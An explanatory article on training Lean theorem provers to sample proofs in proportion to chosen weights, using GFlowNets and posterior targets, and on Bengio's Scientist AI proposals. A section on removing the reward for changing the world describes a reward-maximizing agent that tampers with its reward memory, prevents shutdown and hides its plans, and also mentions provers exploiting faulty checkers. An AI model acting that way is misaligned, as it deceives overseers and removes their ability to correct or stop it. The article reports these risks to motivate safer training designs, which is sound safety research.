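# Training theorem provers to sample proofs: amortized posterior sampling and GFlowNets

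## Background: formal proofs, language-model provers and two training goals

Automated theorem proving is the use of computer programs to find mathematical proofs. In recent systems, a language model writes candidate proofs in a formal language and a separate program, the verifier, checks them. Developers usually train the model to raise the chance that the verifier accepts its output. A smaller line of research aims to train models that produce different proofs with probabilities proportional to weights chosen in advance, so that a proof with twice the weight appears twice as often. Much of this research uses generative flow networks (GFlowNets), which build an object step by step and learn to produce each object with probability proportional to its reward. GFlowNets come from computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's group. Bengio wants to use this kind of sampling in "Scientist AI", a proposed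 system that would explain the world without acting in it.

### A proof in Lean

Most of the relevant experiments run in Lean, a proof assistant: a programming language with a checker that accepts a formal proof only if every step is valid. Lean's *Tactics*, a chapter of the official textbook, proves a small theorem with two tactics. With the names changed, the proof reads:

```
theorem small (r s : Prop) (hr : r) (hs : s) : r ∧ s ∧ r := by
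  apply And.intro hr
  exact And.intro hs hr
```

The first line states the theorem. Here r and s are propositions, hr is a proof of r, hs is a proof of s, and the claim to be proved is "r and s and r". The two indented lines are tactics, commands that change the proof state. A proof state lists the goals still open and the facts available for each. At the start it is

```
hr : r, hs : s ⊢ r ∧ s ∧ r
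```

with the known facts to the left of the ⊢ sign and the goal to the right. And.intro is the rule that a proof of one statement and a proof of another together prove their conjunction. The first tactic applies that rule with hr as the first half, which leaves the goal s ∧ r. The second tactic supplies both remaining halves, and no goals are left.

The same chapter also proves the theorem with five tactics, splitting the goal and closing the pieces one at a time. Lean turns both scripts into the same proof term, the object that its kernel checks. But a language model assigns probabilities to text, so the two scripts are different outputs for the model. A "distribution over proofs" is therefore a distribution over scripts, unless someone merges the equivalent ones.

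For training, researchers reduce the result of Lean's check to a function v(y, x), which equals 1 if the script y proves the theorem x and 0 otherwise. A script with forty valid tactics and one open goal therefore scores 0. Lean also has a placeholder, `sorry`, that closes any goal with only a warning, so the verifier has to reject scripts that contain it.

He, Fried and Welleck (2025), in *Rewarding the Unlikely*, call formal theorem proving a domain with a perfect verifier. The Lean reference manual, however, puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same class as deliberately deceptive ones. It recommends checking them with comparator, a tool that builds the proof in a sandbox, confirms that the theorem statement is unaltered, and can check the proof with several independently written kernels. Careful checking matters for training, which reinforces any text that receives a reward of 1,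 whether or not the proof is valid. Even a sound check doesn't establish that the formal statement captures the intended mathematics, a point central to Jiang, Liang and colleagues' survey of the field, *From Solvers to Research* (2026).

### Tactic by tactic, or the whole proof at once

A language model that proves theorems defines a probability distribution π(y | x), usually called the policy, over the text y it might write given a theorem x. Provers differ in how much they write before Lean checks it.

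Polu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning*, trained a model with 774 million parameters to output one tactic at a time, given the current proof state. A search program picks a promising state, gets eight tactics from the model, runs them in Lean and adds the resulting states to a tree, repeating this up to 512 times. A whole-proof prover instead generates the complete script from the theorem statement, without a tree search. Xin, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5*, point out that such a model must predict the intermediate proof states because it isn't given them, and one wrong prediction can derail the rest of the proof. Their system combines the two approaches. When Lean finds an error, the system cuts the script there, adds the true proof state as a comment and has the model continue.

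Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, describe a recent shift towards generating whole proofs. Jiang and colleagues prefer to treat tactic-by-tactic and whole-proof generation as design choices rather than a simple succession, and many of the 2026 systems in their survey place a prover inside a larger workflow that plans, retrieves lemmas and repairs failed attempts. The choice determines what counts as a step for a sampler. In tactic-by-tactic generation, a step is a tactic with Lean's reply, while in whole-proof generation it is a token of text.

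Provers have improved very fast. Jiang and colleagues list a 2021 result of 29.2% on the 244 test problems of miniF2F, a benchmark of mostly competition mathematics, and a later result in which the system Seed-Prover solved 243 of them. The distribution-matching experiments in Lean used much smaller systems. *Proof Flow* (Ho, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) started from a model with 350 million parameters, and Kruszewski and colleagues started from one with 7 billion. Their absolute scores are therefore a poor measure of what provers can now do, and the comparisons between training methods matter more.

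### How provers learn

Training starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to predict each next token of existing proofs. Xin and colleagues used about 9.6 million sequences for this stage. The supply of proofs limits this method, since most formal statements don't come with one.

Expert iteration gets around that by training the prover on proofs it has found itself. Polu and colleagues ran proof searches on a set of statements, kept the proofs that Lean accepted, and fine-tuned the model on the proof steps found so far, with duplicates removed. They then repeated the process with the improved model. Over eight rounds, the prover's success rate in a single search rose from 56.3% to 62.6% on held-out theorems from mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library.

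Reinforcement learning also uses the failed attempts. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which needs less memory than the older algorithm it modifies. GRPO samples a group of attempts at one theorem and scores each by how many standard deviations its reward lies above or below the group's average. It then raises the probability of the attempts above the average and lowers that of the attempts below it, with a cap on how far an update pushes any one attempt.

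If all attempts at a theorem succeed, or all fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that theorem. Xin and colleagues therefore trained on roughly 4,500 theorems that their fine-tuned model proved some of the time, with 32 attempts at each. They also subtracted a small penalty for drifting away from the base model, the prover as it stood before this stage. This makes the method KL-regularized reinforcement learning, named after the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures the drift. *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (2025) follows the same order, first adding verified attempts to the fine-tuning data and then applying GRPO.

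### Two goals

The first goal, used in reinforcement learning with a verifier, is to maximize the policy's expected reward. Since the reward is 1 if the verifier accepts the output and 0 otherwise, this means maximizing the probability that the output is accepted. The second goal is to make the policy match a target distribution p(y | x) over accepted proofs.

Suppose a theorem has three accepted proofs, A, B and C. The base model writes them with probabilities 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01, and the other 90% of the time it writes something that Lean rejects. A policy that always writes A earns the maximum reward, as does one that writes A, B and C 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, or in any other split. Reward maximization therefore doesn't determine the split, which depends on accidents of training. Distribution matching specifies a single correct split, such as the 60/30/10 split that preserves the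 base model's relative probabilities.

*Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* (Hu, Jain and colleagues, 2023), a paper from Bengio's group, demonstrates the difference on a toy task. GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, was prompted for random integers drawn uniformly between 0 and 100. Before further training, its answers were heavily skewed towards some numbers. Reinforcement learning with an equal reward for every valid integer taught the model to give valid integers but left the skew in place, because the expected gradient is zero once every output earns the same reward. GFlowNet training cut the KL divergence from the uniform distribution from 3.37 to about 0.0001. The example shows what each objective trains a model to do, but uniform integers are trivial to sample without a language model, and it remains open how well either objective works when good outputs are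 rare.

### Drawing proofs given that they are correct

The 60–30–10 split above has a Bayesian reading. The base model's distribution is the prior: how probable each script is before anyone runs Lean. Now condition on the fact that Lean accepts the script. The result is the posterior,

p(y | x) = π_base(y | x) · v(y, x) / Z(x),

where Z(x), the partition function, is the sum of π_base(y | x) · v(y, x) over all possible scripts. With a verdict of 0 or 1, Z is simply the base model's acceptance rate, here 0.1. Dividing by it turns 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01 into 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. This is the target that Kruszewski and colleagues chose, and others are possible. The word "posterior" should not suggest any remaining doubt about the theorem, which a single accepted proof settles. The uncertainty is over which proof the base model would have written.

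Computing the weight of one given script is easy, because it only requires running the model once to get the script's probability and Lean once to check whether it is accepted. Sampling from the posterior is hard. A program that writes a proof one token at a time would need to know, for every candidate next token, the total probability of all accepted proofs that begin that way, and there are far too many continuations to sum over. Hu and colleagues met the same obstacle with chains of reasoning, where the question and the answer are known but the chain between them is hidden. A language model can score any complete chain but cannot directly draw chains in proportion to their scores.

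One exact way to sample from the posterior is to draw scripts from the base model until Lean accepts one. This takes 1/Z attempts on average, which is ten in the example and ten thousand for a theorem that the base model proves once in ten thousand tries. Attempts on one theorem don't reduce the number needed for the next.

Amortized posterior sampling replaces that repeated computation with a single training run, which produces a network that draws approximate posterior samples directly, for new theorems as well as old ones. Ho and colleagues describe this as moving the computation for search from the time of use to training. *GFlowNets for AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (2023) starts from a simpler case, a network trained with squared error to approximate a sum too large to compute. In the case of provers, a network trained this way to predict from the theorem alone whether Lean will accept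 the base model's attempt learns to estimate Z. GFlowNets extend the idea from sums to sampling, through losses such as trajectory balance. Drawing from the base model until Lean accepts a proof is slow but exact, whereas an amortized sampler may be badly off on a theorem unlike those in its training set, and it can still write proofs that Lean rejects.

### Two ways to miss a target

Because the match is approximate, it matters how one measures the mismatch. The KL divergence comes in two directions:

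- Reverse KL: KL(π ‖ p) = Σ π(y | x) · log( π(y | x) / p(y | x) )
- Forward KL: KL(p ‖ π) = Σ p(y | x) · log( p(y | x) / π(y | x) )

Both are zero when policy and target agree exactly. Reverse KL averages over what the policy writes, so it penalizes scripts that the target rules out and hardly notices proofs the policy never produces. Forward KL averages over the target, and a proof that the policy has dropped costs a great deal. The three-proof example shows how far apart the two can be (natural logarithms):

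| Policy | A | B | C | Rejected | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.90 | infinite | 2.30 |
| Always A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.51 | infinite |
| Half right, in proportion | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.50 | infinite | 0.69 |
| Target | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Reverse KL is lower for the policy that no longer produces two of the three proofs than for the one that fails half the time. Forward KL reverses this ranking, because it is infinite for the policy that omits two proofs. Practical methods often give failed proofs a small nonzero probability under the target, which keeps reverse KL finite. Kruszewski and colleagues call reverse KL mode-seeking and forward KL mass-covering, and they attribute much of the loss of diversity under reinforcement learning to its implicit use of reverse KL.

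### Counting successes

The standard score for a prover is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled attempts is a correct proof. If a policy proves a theorem with probability p per attempt, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Nobody knows p, and plugging in the observed success rate gives an answer that is too low on average. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, use an unbiased estimate instead. Sample n attempts, with n at least k, count the c correct ones, and compute

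pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the chance that k attempts picked from the n are all failures. With n = 10, c = 2 and k = 3 it is 56/120, so pass@3 is about 0.53; the naive formula gives 0.49. The final score is the average over theorems.

Pass@1 measures precision, and pass@k for large k measures coverage. A theorem that a policy proves on average once in 200 attempts adds only 0.005 to the sum behind pass@1 but about 0.72 to the sum behind pass@256. Sampling settings also affect scores. Chen and colleagues found that, for one code model, a low temperature (less random sampling) was best for pass@1 and a much higher one was best for pass@100. Scores for different kinds of prover aren't directly comparable either, because an "attempt" can mean different things. In the system of Polu and colleagues, one attempt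 was an entire tree search.

Coverage and diversity are different, though easy to confuse. For a single theorem, pass@k depends only on the total probability of acceptance, not on how that probability is divided among proofs. The policy that always writes A therefore scores 1 at every k, as the target does. Diversity helps on theorems where the policy's most likely approach fails and a rarer one works, so a gain in pass@256 is indirect evidence that a prover still produces diverse proofs.

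It is still unclear how many theorems provers that learn to sample prove, and in how many attempts, compared with provers that maximize acceptance. It is also unclear whether matching a distribution avoids the dynamics of reward maximization or creates the same pressure through a different loss.

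## Why Bengio's group wants proofs and explanations sampled

Bengio and his collaborators argued for sampling in three documents published between 2024 and 2026. Their two main reasons are that a sampler can cover many good answers where a maximizer may settle on one, and that a sampler can be trained without any reward for changing the world. They proposed sampling conjectures in 2024, theories about the world in 2025, and statements such as the lemmas of a proof sketch in 2026. Formal proofs of the kind that Lean checks are related to these proposals but are not their main subject.

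### Covering many good answers

Bengio and Malkin (2024), in *Machine Learning and Information Theory Concepts Towards an AI Mathematician*, ask which training objective could lead a program to discover theorems as well as prove them. They propose an objective based on compression. A good library of theorems is short, yet many other provable statements follow from it in a few steps. A new theorem is useful if adding it to the library lets many more statements be proved in a few steps.

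Suppose a score R(t) captures how interesting a conjecture t is. To find conjectures with high scores, the program can't check every statement, and it can't rely on random guessing because provable statements are so rare among all expressible ones. Bengio and Whitammer suggest a GFlowNet with R as its reward, because it would look for all the interesting conjectures, while reinforcement learning, as they describe it, searches for a single t with the highest score.

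Bengio's group doesn't have a usable reward R. Measuring how well a library compresses all provable statements takes far too much computation, so they suggest proxies, such as how often later proofs use a theorem. They also expect useful theorems to be surprising. To measure surprise, the program must estimate, before any proof exists, the probability q that a statement is true. Its uncertainty is −q log q − (1 − q) log(1 − q), which peaks at q = 1/2, where the program would learn the most from a proof or a counterexample. The 2026 design also centres on this kind of estimate.

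Bengio and Whitammer treat proving the conjectures as a separate task. They propose a goal-conditioned policy, a program that takes a target statement as input and chooses steps towards it, with lemmas as intermediate goals. They recommend starting with existing reinforcement learning methods, which maximize a reward. Their essay, the document most directly about mathematics, therefore recommends sampling to choose what to prove and maximization to prove it. This division is sensible if one proof is enough to settle a conjecture, while a mathematician can use many conjectures. The essay is therefore weak support for training the prover itself as a sampler.

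The case is stronger for theories about the world. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, describe a Scientist AI with a world model that generates causal theories and an inference machine that answers questions by averaging over them. The weight of each theory is its Bayesian posterior,

p(theory | data) ∝ p(data | theory) · p(theory),

where the prior p(theory) halves with every extra bit needed to write the theory down. Ten extra bits cost a factor of 1,024.

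Imagine two theories that explain the data equally well and are equally short. Under the first, a proposed action causes harm with probability 0.60, and under the second, with probability 0.02. The posterior average is 0.31. A learner trained by ordinary maximum likelihood can put all its probability on the second theory and report 0.02 without lowering its likelihood. A reward-maximizing prover could drop two of three accepted proofs for the same reason, but here the dropped theory may be the one that predicts the harm. Bengio and colleagues (2025) compare maximum likelihood to reward maximization, which can converge on any one high-reward policy, and the Bayesian approach to reward matching, which seeks all of them.

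Bengio's group names GFlowNets as one way to approximate the posterior, but acknowledges that researchers had tried such methods only on domain-specific theories short enough for a small network to generate. Another problem, which more computing power eases but doesn't solve, is that the network never sees samples from the target distribution, only the scores of the theories it tries. It is like a visually impaired person with an altimeter who has to find every mountain in the world. The objective is to cover all the good theories, but the network may keep missing those that training never visits. As a partial remedy, the group suggests supplying all the theories that human scientists have already proposed.

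### Removing the reward for changing the world

The other reason to avoid maximization is that it could lead a very capable system to hack its reward or tamper with it. Bengio and colleagues (2025) distinguish the two. In reward hacking, an AI satisfies the letter of a badly specified goal but misses its point, much as a company exploits a legal loophole. In reward tampering, the AI takes control of the mechanism that delivers the reward.

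Bengio's group argues that a generalist agent running on a computer could tamper with its reward, because the memory that stores the reward is part of the world the agent can affect. The textbook theory of reinforcement learning instead places the reward mechanism outside the agent's environment. Overwriting the memory would yield the maximum reward at every step, which is more than the agent could get by doing its tasks as intended. People might stop this, so a policy that maximizes long-run reward would also prevent shutdown and hide its plans until it could do so. They compare such an agent to a bear that does tricks for fish as a cub and takes the fish once it is grown.

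The argument depends on an agent having wide-ranging means of action, a long planning horizon and a good understanding of its own training. A prover that writes Lean scripts has little of any of these, and the authors acknowledge that people might safely operate narrow agents with sufficiently limited capabilities. Reward hacking is the more immediate worry for a prover, because a policy can learn to exploit a faulty checker.

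In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) turn the concern into a requirement on training, which they call consequence-invariance. Informally, it requires that no signal in the objective, the update rule or the choice among saved versions of the model favour a model because of the actual, predicted or desired effects of deploying its answers. The model may still learn to forecast consequences, including those of its own answers. Developers may also record what happened after deployment and add it to the data for a later training run, but they may not select a model because its answers led to outcomes they liked.

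The formal version uses symmetry. Let σ be a reshuffling of possible worlds that leaves the past alone and sends every event to one with the same prior probability. Write Q(y | x) for the model's probability of y given x, and σQ for the model whose answers are reshuffled accordingly. Then:

- A model is consequence-invariant if Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx) for every σ and every allowed query.
- An objective J is consequence-invariant if J(Q) = J(σQ).
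- A training process is consequence-invariant if a step from Q to Q′ is exactly as likely as a step from σQ to σQ′.

Suppose a future event has two outcomes, heads and tails, and the prior is symmetric between them. An objective that favours models whose deployment leads to heads breaks the rule, because it would favour different models once σ swaps the outcomes. An objective that measures only the distance from the posterior satisfies the rule, because every such σ leaves the posterior unchanged.

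The requirement applies to the objective and the training process. Bengio and colleagues (2026) don't expect a half-trained model to be invariant, because it will make lopsided errors. The protection has gaps even in theory. In their example, a number takes random steps left or right, and the deployed predictions can influence the steps. Invariance rules out a model that steers the number towards some point to the right of zero from both sides, but it allows steering towards zero, which is symmetric about zero. They also concede that the formal requirement is hard to verify from a model's behaviour, and they leave its exact relation to the informal one for future work. They use consequence-invariance to support a bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous model. A later section considers whether training against Lean satisfies the requirement.

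An appendix to the 2026 paper addresses the objection that a system that only predicts might lose out to agents, since research requires running experiments, searching databases and executing code. It proposes that ordinary, auditable code or human researchers, rather than the predicting model, decide what to do. Tool use is acceptable if it reduces the error on the current query and if the result enters the model only as information. Any learned component that selects tool calls should be judged by whether it improves the training objective J, which measures distance from the posterior. Under these rules, outside code could run Lean on a candidate proof and pass the result to the model. According to the appendix, training the model itself through interaction and feedback on downstream effects would bring back the pressure the design is meant to exclude. The appendix offers no experiments,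 so it remains open whether such a system could keep up with an agent trained end to end.

Bengio and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that, even without a reward, sampling high-probability plans "might mimic reward maximization". To counter this, they propose asking the system about hypothetical worlds in which its output has no influence, and screening its answers for harm. A proof is also a plan, in the limited sense that each tactic serves the goal of proving the theorem.

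### A proof sketch as a latent variable

The 2026 design has two learned parts. The Predictor takes a context x and a statement y and returns Q(y | x), its estimate of the posterior probability that y is true. The Explainer is a "learned amortized proposal model" that takes the same query and generates a few other relevant statements. Bengio and colleagues (2026) illustrate these roles with a proof sketch, which they treat as a latent variable, something unobserved that would help explain or settle the question. A good sketch may justify more confidence in a conjecture than a direct guess would.

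They don't work through the example, but their definitions determine how it would go. Let x be the axioms of arithmetic and let y be the conjecture that n³ − n is divisible by 3 for every whole number n. The probabilities below are invented.

1. Asked directly, the Predictor gives y a probability of 0.70.
2. The Explainer proposes two lemmas. Lemma A is that n³ − n = (n − 1) · n · (n + 1). Lemma B is that one of any three consecutive whole numbers is divisible by 3.
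3. The Predictor scores the lemmas: 0.95 for A, and 0.90 for B given A. Both hold with probability 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855.
4. The Predictor scores the conjecture in each case. If both lemmas hold, it gives y 0.99. If either fails, it gives 0.40, since y could be true for some other reason.
5. The average is 0.855 × 0.99 + 0.145 × 0.40, or about 0.90.

In general, the system computes

Q(y | x) ≈ Σ Q(z | x) · Q(y | x, z),

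where z runs over the possible combinations of true and false lemmas. Ten lemmas have 1,024 combinations, so the system draws truth values at random from the Predictor's own probabilities and averages the results. It can repeat this with several sketches.

Unlike the text of a chain of thought, the lemmas are statements that are true or false. A language model's probability for a sentence depends on both how plausible the claim is and how likely someone is to word it that way. The Predictor's probability depends only on the claim, so the system can multiply probabilities along an argument. But a prover's probability for a Lean script depends on the wording.

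The conjecture in the example is a theorem, so its posterior probability given the axioms is 1. The 0.90 is below 1 because computation is limited, not because evidence is missing. If the Predictor were perfectly coherent, the direct answer and the average would agree for any choice of lemmas, by the law of total probability. Bengio's group can therefore call the Explainer a way to save computation rather than an independent source of truth. The choice of sketch matters only because real networks are incoherent, as with the 0.70 and 0.90 above. An Explainer trained to find the sketch that raises confidence most would tend to find sketches that exploit the Predictor's mistakes. Averaging over several sampled sketches makes the answer depend less on any one of them, but it doesn't help if they all exploit the same mistake.

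The training objective is supposed to penalize such disagreements. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) measured them in seven frontier language models that had no such training. Each model gave the probability of a claim, then separately gave the probabilities of the hidden causes and of the claim given each cause. Potash compared the direct answer with the average of the conditional probabilities, weighted by the probabilities of the causes. For GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, the mean difference was less than two percentage points. The gaps were largest when a claim combined several linked sub-claims and the evidence was given in words instead of numbers, the part of the test most like a proof sketch. On that part, Claude Haiku 5.5 had a mean gap of 0.80 in log-odds, equivalent to moving from 50% to 69%.

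Averaging did not reliably help. When the two answers were far apart, the average was closer to the truth in 64% of cases for Gemini 3.8 Flash, but had the larger mean error for Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. Potash supplied the hidden causes himself and asked about things like unreliable sources and faulty machines, so the test is relevant to the Predictor's half of the design but doesn't measure how well an Explainer would choose lemmas.

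The least settled part of the proposal is how the Explainer learns to choose explanations. In 2025 the group suggested a GFlowNet objective for finding short explanations, arguments or proofs that reduce the uncertainty of a prediction, similar to Hu and colleagues' work on hidden chains of reasoning. Such an objective favours sketches that make the inference machine confident, even wrongly, so it relies on sound probabilities. The 2026 paper gives no loss for the Explainer. It compares the Explainer's output to chains of thought, citing Hu and colleagues among others, and mentions GFlowNets only in the title of a reference. It is natural to read the two papers together as proposing a GFlowNet-trained Explainer, but the group has not committed to one.

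### What a Lean prover can test

The three kinds of object differ in what sets their target frequencies and in how anyone can check a sample:

| Object | Target frequency | Check on a sample |
|---|---|---|
| Conjecture | Proportional to its interest, R(t) | Search for a proof or counterexample |
| Formal proof | Proportional to a chosen weight | Run Lean |
| Explanatory statement | Posterior probability for whole theories; unspecified for the Explainer's proposals | Ask the Predictor how probable it is |

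A Lean prover tests the sampling of formal proofs, which has the cleanest score of the three cases because Lean checks proofs without relying on another neural network. If amortized sampling failed here, there would be little reason to expect it to work for explanations, where the score is an estimate. Success would show that a network can learn to sample long, structured arguments from a score alone, but not whether a Predictor's probabilities are accurate or whether sketches improve them. A sketch can also be useful when it is incomplete, whereas Lean rejects a script with even one open goal.

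The Lean experiments start from pretrained language models and fine-tune them, as Ho and colleagues did in *Proof Flow*. Bengio and colleagues (2026) don't want to initialize the Predictor from such a model, to avoid inheriting human goals from human text. They accept, however, that fine-tuning experiments with their own objective and data could provide evidence.

LawZero, the organization developing Scientist AI, has published no such experiment on mathematics. As of November 2026, its research page listed the 2025 proposal, a non-technical overview of the design, and a study of whether language models can detect disturbances to their internal activations.

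## Choosing the distribution that proofs should follow

Training a prover to sample proofs requires first deciding how often each proof should appear. Lean accepts or rejects a script but doesn't rank the scripts it accepts, so the relative frequencies have to come from the designer, the base model, or a mixture of the two.

Take a more lopsided version of the earlier three-proof example. The base model writes proof A with probability 0.08, B with 0.015 and C with 0.005, and Lean rejects everything else it writes. Suppose for the moment that no other accepted scripts exist. The main candidates for the target are:

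- reward alone, p(y) ∝ R(y), where R is whatever reward the designer assigns
- the filtered base model, p(y) ∝ base(y) · v(y), where v(y) is Lean's verdict of 1 or 0
- the tilted base model, p(y) ∝ base(y) · exp(v(y)/β), where a smaller β favours accepted scripts more strongly
- a sharpened or "power" distribution, which raises another target to a power above 1 and rescales it to sum to 1

When R is Lean's verdict, they divide the probability as follows. The last column is KL(p ‖ base), the divergence from the base model.

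| Target | A | B | C | Rejected | KL from base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.08 | 0.015 | 0.005 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Reward alone | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 | 2.91 |
| Filtered | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0 | 2.30 |
| Tilted, β = 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 1.58 |
| Tilted, β = 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.0004 | 2.30 |
| Filtered, then squared | 0.96 | 0.034 | 0.004 | 0 | 2.42 |

*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) proves in general, as the earlier example suggested, that pure reward maximization ranks all rows with no rejected scripts equally.

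### Filtering and tilting

The filtered target is the posterior defined earlier, with Z again equal to 0.10. Kruszewski and colleagues justify this target on the grounds that it has the smallest KL divergence from the base model among all distributions that produce only accepted scripts. This divergence is ln(1/Z), which here is ln 10, or 2.30.

If a statement is false, or a faulty translation has made it unprovable, Z is 0 and the filtered target doesn't exist. The tilted target always exists, because it keeps rejected scripts and multiplies the weight of accepted ones by e^(1/β). It is also the optimum of KL-regularized reinforcement learning with penalty strength β, as *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives.

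The share that tilting leaves on rejected scripts is

(1 − Z) / (1 − Z + Z · e^(1/β)),

which depends on the theorem as well as on β. At β = 0.1 the share is 0.04% in the example, but 31% for a theorem that the base model proves once in ten thousand attempts. At β = 0.25 the two figures are 14% and 99.5%. A single β for a whole training set is therefore strict on easy theorems and lenient on hard ones.

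As β shrinks, the tilted target approaches the filtered one. In Kruszewski and colleagues' Lean experiments, the reinforcement learning baselines with a KL penalty used β = 0.1 or β = 0.001. At 0.001, the tilted target multiplies the weight of correct proofs by e^1000 relative to incorrect ones, so the two targets are practically the same for any theorem the base model has a realistic chance of proving. If a prover trained with this β loses diversity, the target isn't the cause, which fits Kruszewski and colleagues' explanation that reverse KL is responsible.

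A toy experiment in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) supports them. Its policies chose each symbol based only on the previous one, so they couldn't match the target exactly. The eight random base models produced valid output 25% to 42% of the time. KL-penalized training pushed validity towards 100% and diversity towards zero, and it ended far from the target. Among policies of this kind, the one closest to the target by forward KL was valid only 43% of the time on average, even though the target contains only valid outputs.

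### Flatter and sharper targets

The uniform, filtered and squared rows are all cases of p(y) ∝ base(y)^γ · v(y), with γ equal to 0, 1 and 2 respectively. As γ grows, the policy approaches one that always writes A.

Lochab and colleagues argue for the uniform end, mainly because it is more robust. If approach A stops working on a related theorem, the uniform policy still succeeds two thirds of the time, the filtered policy 20% and the squared policy 4%. They prove that the uniform policy has the best worst-case success rate when one approach fails. The average case supports their argument less, because if each approach is equally likely to fail, all three policies succeed two thirds of the time on a single attempt. Diversity helps on repeated attempts. If A fails and each policy gets ten tries, the uniform policy almost always succeeds, the filtered policy succeeds 89% of the time and the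 squared policy 32%.

They also tested a version of GRPO that penalizes uneven probabilities among correct answers. On informal mathematics, with models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, it raised pass@64 on the AIME 2024 competition problems by up to 10 percentage points and kept pass@1 competitive. This gain is over GRPO, which tends to concentrate on a few answers, so it doesn't show that a uniform target beats a filtered one. The filtered target also keeps information that the uniform one discards. A base model trained on many proofs may write A more often because that approach usually works.

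The case for sharpening also starts from Hu and colleagues' observation that continuations with high likelihood are more likely to be fluent or accurate. They fine-tuned GPT-2 XL as a GFlowNet to sample whole sentences in proportion to base(y)^(1/T), with T below 1. At low temperatures, its sentences were more likely than those from diverse beam search. With five times the compute, beam search produced sentences of comparable likelihood, but the GFlowNet's were more varied.

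Lowering the temperature at each token, as most software does, gives a different distribution. If A starts with one tactic and B and C both start with another, squaring the filtered probabilities at each choice first turns 0.80 against 0.20 into 0.94 against 0.06, then splits the 0.06 between B and C. B ends up with 5.3%, compared with 3.4% from squaring the probabilities of complete scripts, because it shares its first step with C.

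Sharpening can also be used without a verifier, but its effect then depends on how the base model fails. If the 90% of samples that fail are all the same wrong script, squaring the base model's probabilities and renormalizing raises the share of failures to 99%. If they are spread over 900 different scripts with probability 0.001 each, squaring lowers it to 12%.

### Why reward alone is risky over text

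The uniform row looks reasonable because the example has only three accepted scripts and gives failures zero reward, but neither is true of real text. GFlowNet losses use the logarithm of the reward, so practitioners usually give failures a small positive reward. Ho and colleagues gave a finished proof a reward of 1 and a tactic sequence that ends in a Lean error a reward of at most e^−15.

A factor of e^15 is about 3.3 million, but there are about 81 million strings of four printable characters, and Lean would reject nearly all of them as proofs. Their total weight at e^−15 each is about 25, while A, B and C together have a weight of 3. A policy that matched this target perfectly would write four-character failures at least eight times as often as a proof, before counting longer strings. Lowering the reward for failures helps only with short scripts, because each extra character multiplies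 the number of strings by 95. For scripts of 100 characters, the log-reward of a failure would have to be below about −455 to keep failures from outweighing the proofs.

Including the base model's probability as a factor in the target removes the problem. The base model's probabilities for all strings sum to 1, so if each failure has weight base(y) · e^−15, all failures together weigh at most e^−15, which is negligible next to Z = 0.10. The result is the tilted target with β = 1/15. Failures regain half the probability only on theorems that the base model proves about three times in ten million attempts. Hu and colleagues' targets for infilling, constrained generation and hidden reasoning all contain such a factor. Their target for constrained text is the language model's probability times a constraint, which gives the filtered target if the constraint is Lean's verdict.

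A short training run may never get close enough to the reward-alone optimum for this to matter, because the policy starts as a pretrained model that rarely writes random characters, and training uses only proofs that the model samples or is given as examples. Still, it would be a drawback of the objective if optimizing it more thoroughly made the prover worse.

Giving failures a reward of exactly zero doesn't make the uniform target workable either. Lean ignores comments, so an accepted script stays accepted when any of about 141 trillion possible ten-letter comments is added. A uniform distribution over accepted scripts up to some maximum length would consist almost entirely of scripts padded in this way, and without a maximum length no uniform distribution exists. In their analysis of how training reduces diversity, Lochab and colleagues avoid this problem by treating each answer as a cluster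 of solutions that share a strategy. A prover would need a rule for deciding when two scripts belong to the same cluster.

Their other argument for uniformity has the same counting problem. They state that the uniform policy uniquely maximizes expected reward plus an entropy bonus with a sufficiently small coefficient τ, but this holds only in the limit as τ goes to zero. For any positive τ, the maximizer gives each rejected string a weight of 1 and each accepted string a weight of e^(1/τ), so the rejected strings can again receive most of the probability if there are enough of them.

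The two kinds of target can also be mixed. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes dividing each outcome's reward by its current probability, so that outcomes are sampled in proportion to reward, and adding a KL penalty that pulls the result towards the base model. The strength of the penalty sets how much the base model influences the result.

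### Length penalties and partial credit

A length penalty can solve the counting problem without a base model if it is steep enough. The number of possible texts doubles with each extra bit, so the penalty must at least halve a text's weight with each extra bit, as the Scientist AI's prior over theories does. Under a milder penalty, the total weight of texts grows with their length.

The base model already supplies a penalty of this kind. The quantity −log₂ base(y) is the number of bits required to encode a script under the model, about 3.6 for A and 7.6 for C. The four-bit difference means that the model gives A 16 times the probability of C. Since this penalty depends on a script's probability rather than its character count, a long but routine proof can have a small penalty.

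Designers may still want shorter proofs than the base model tends to write. Suppose that proof A takes six tactics, B two and C four, and that each tactic halves a proof's weight. The filtered probabilities of 80%, 15% and 5% then become 24%, 71% and 6%. This preference is legitimate, but it changes what the prover should write, so designers should treat it as part of the target rather than a training detail.

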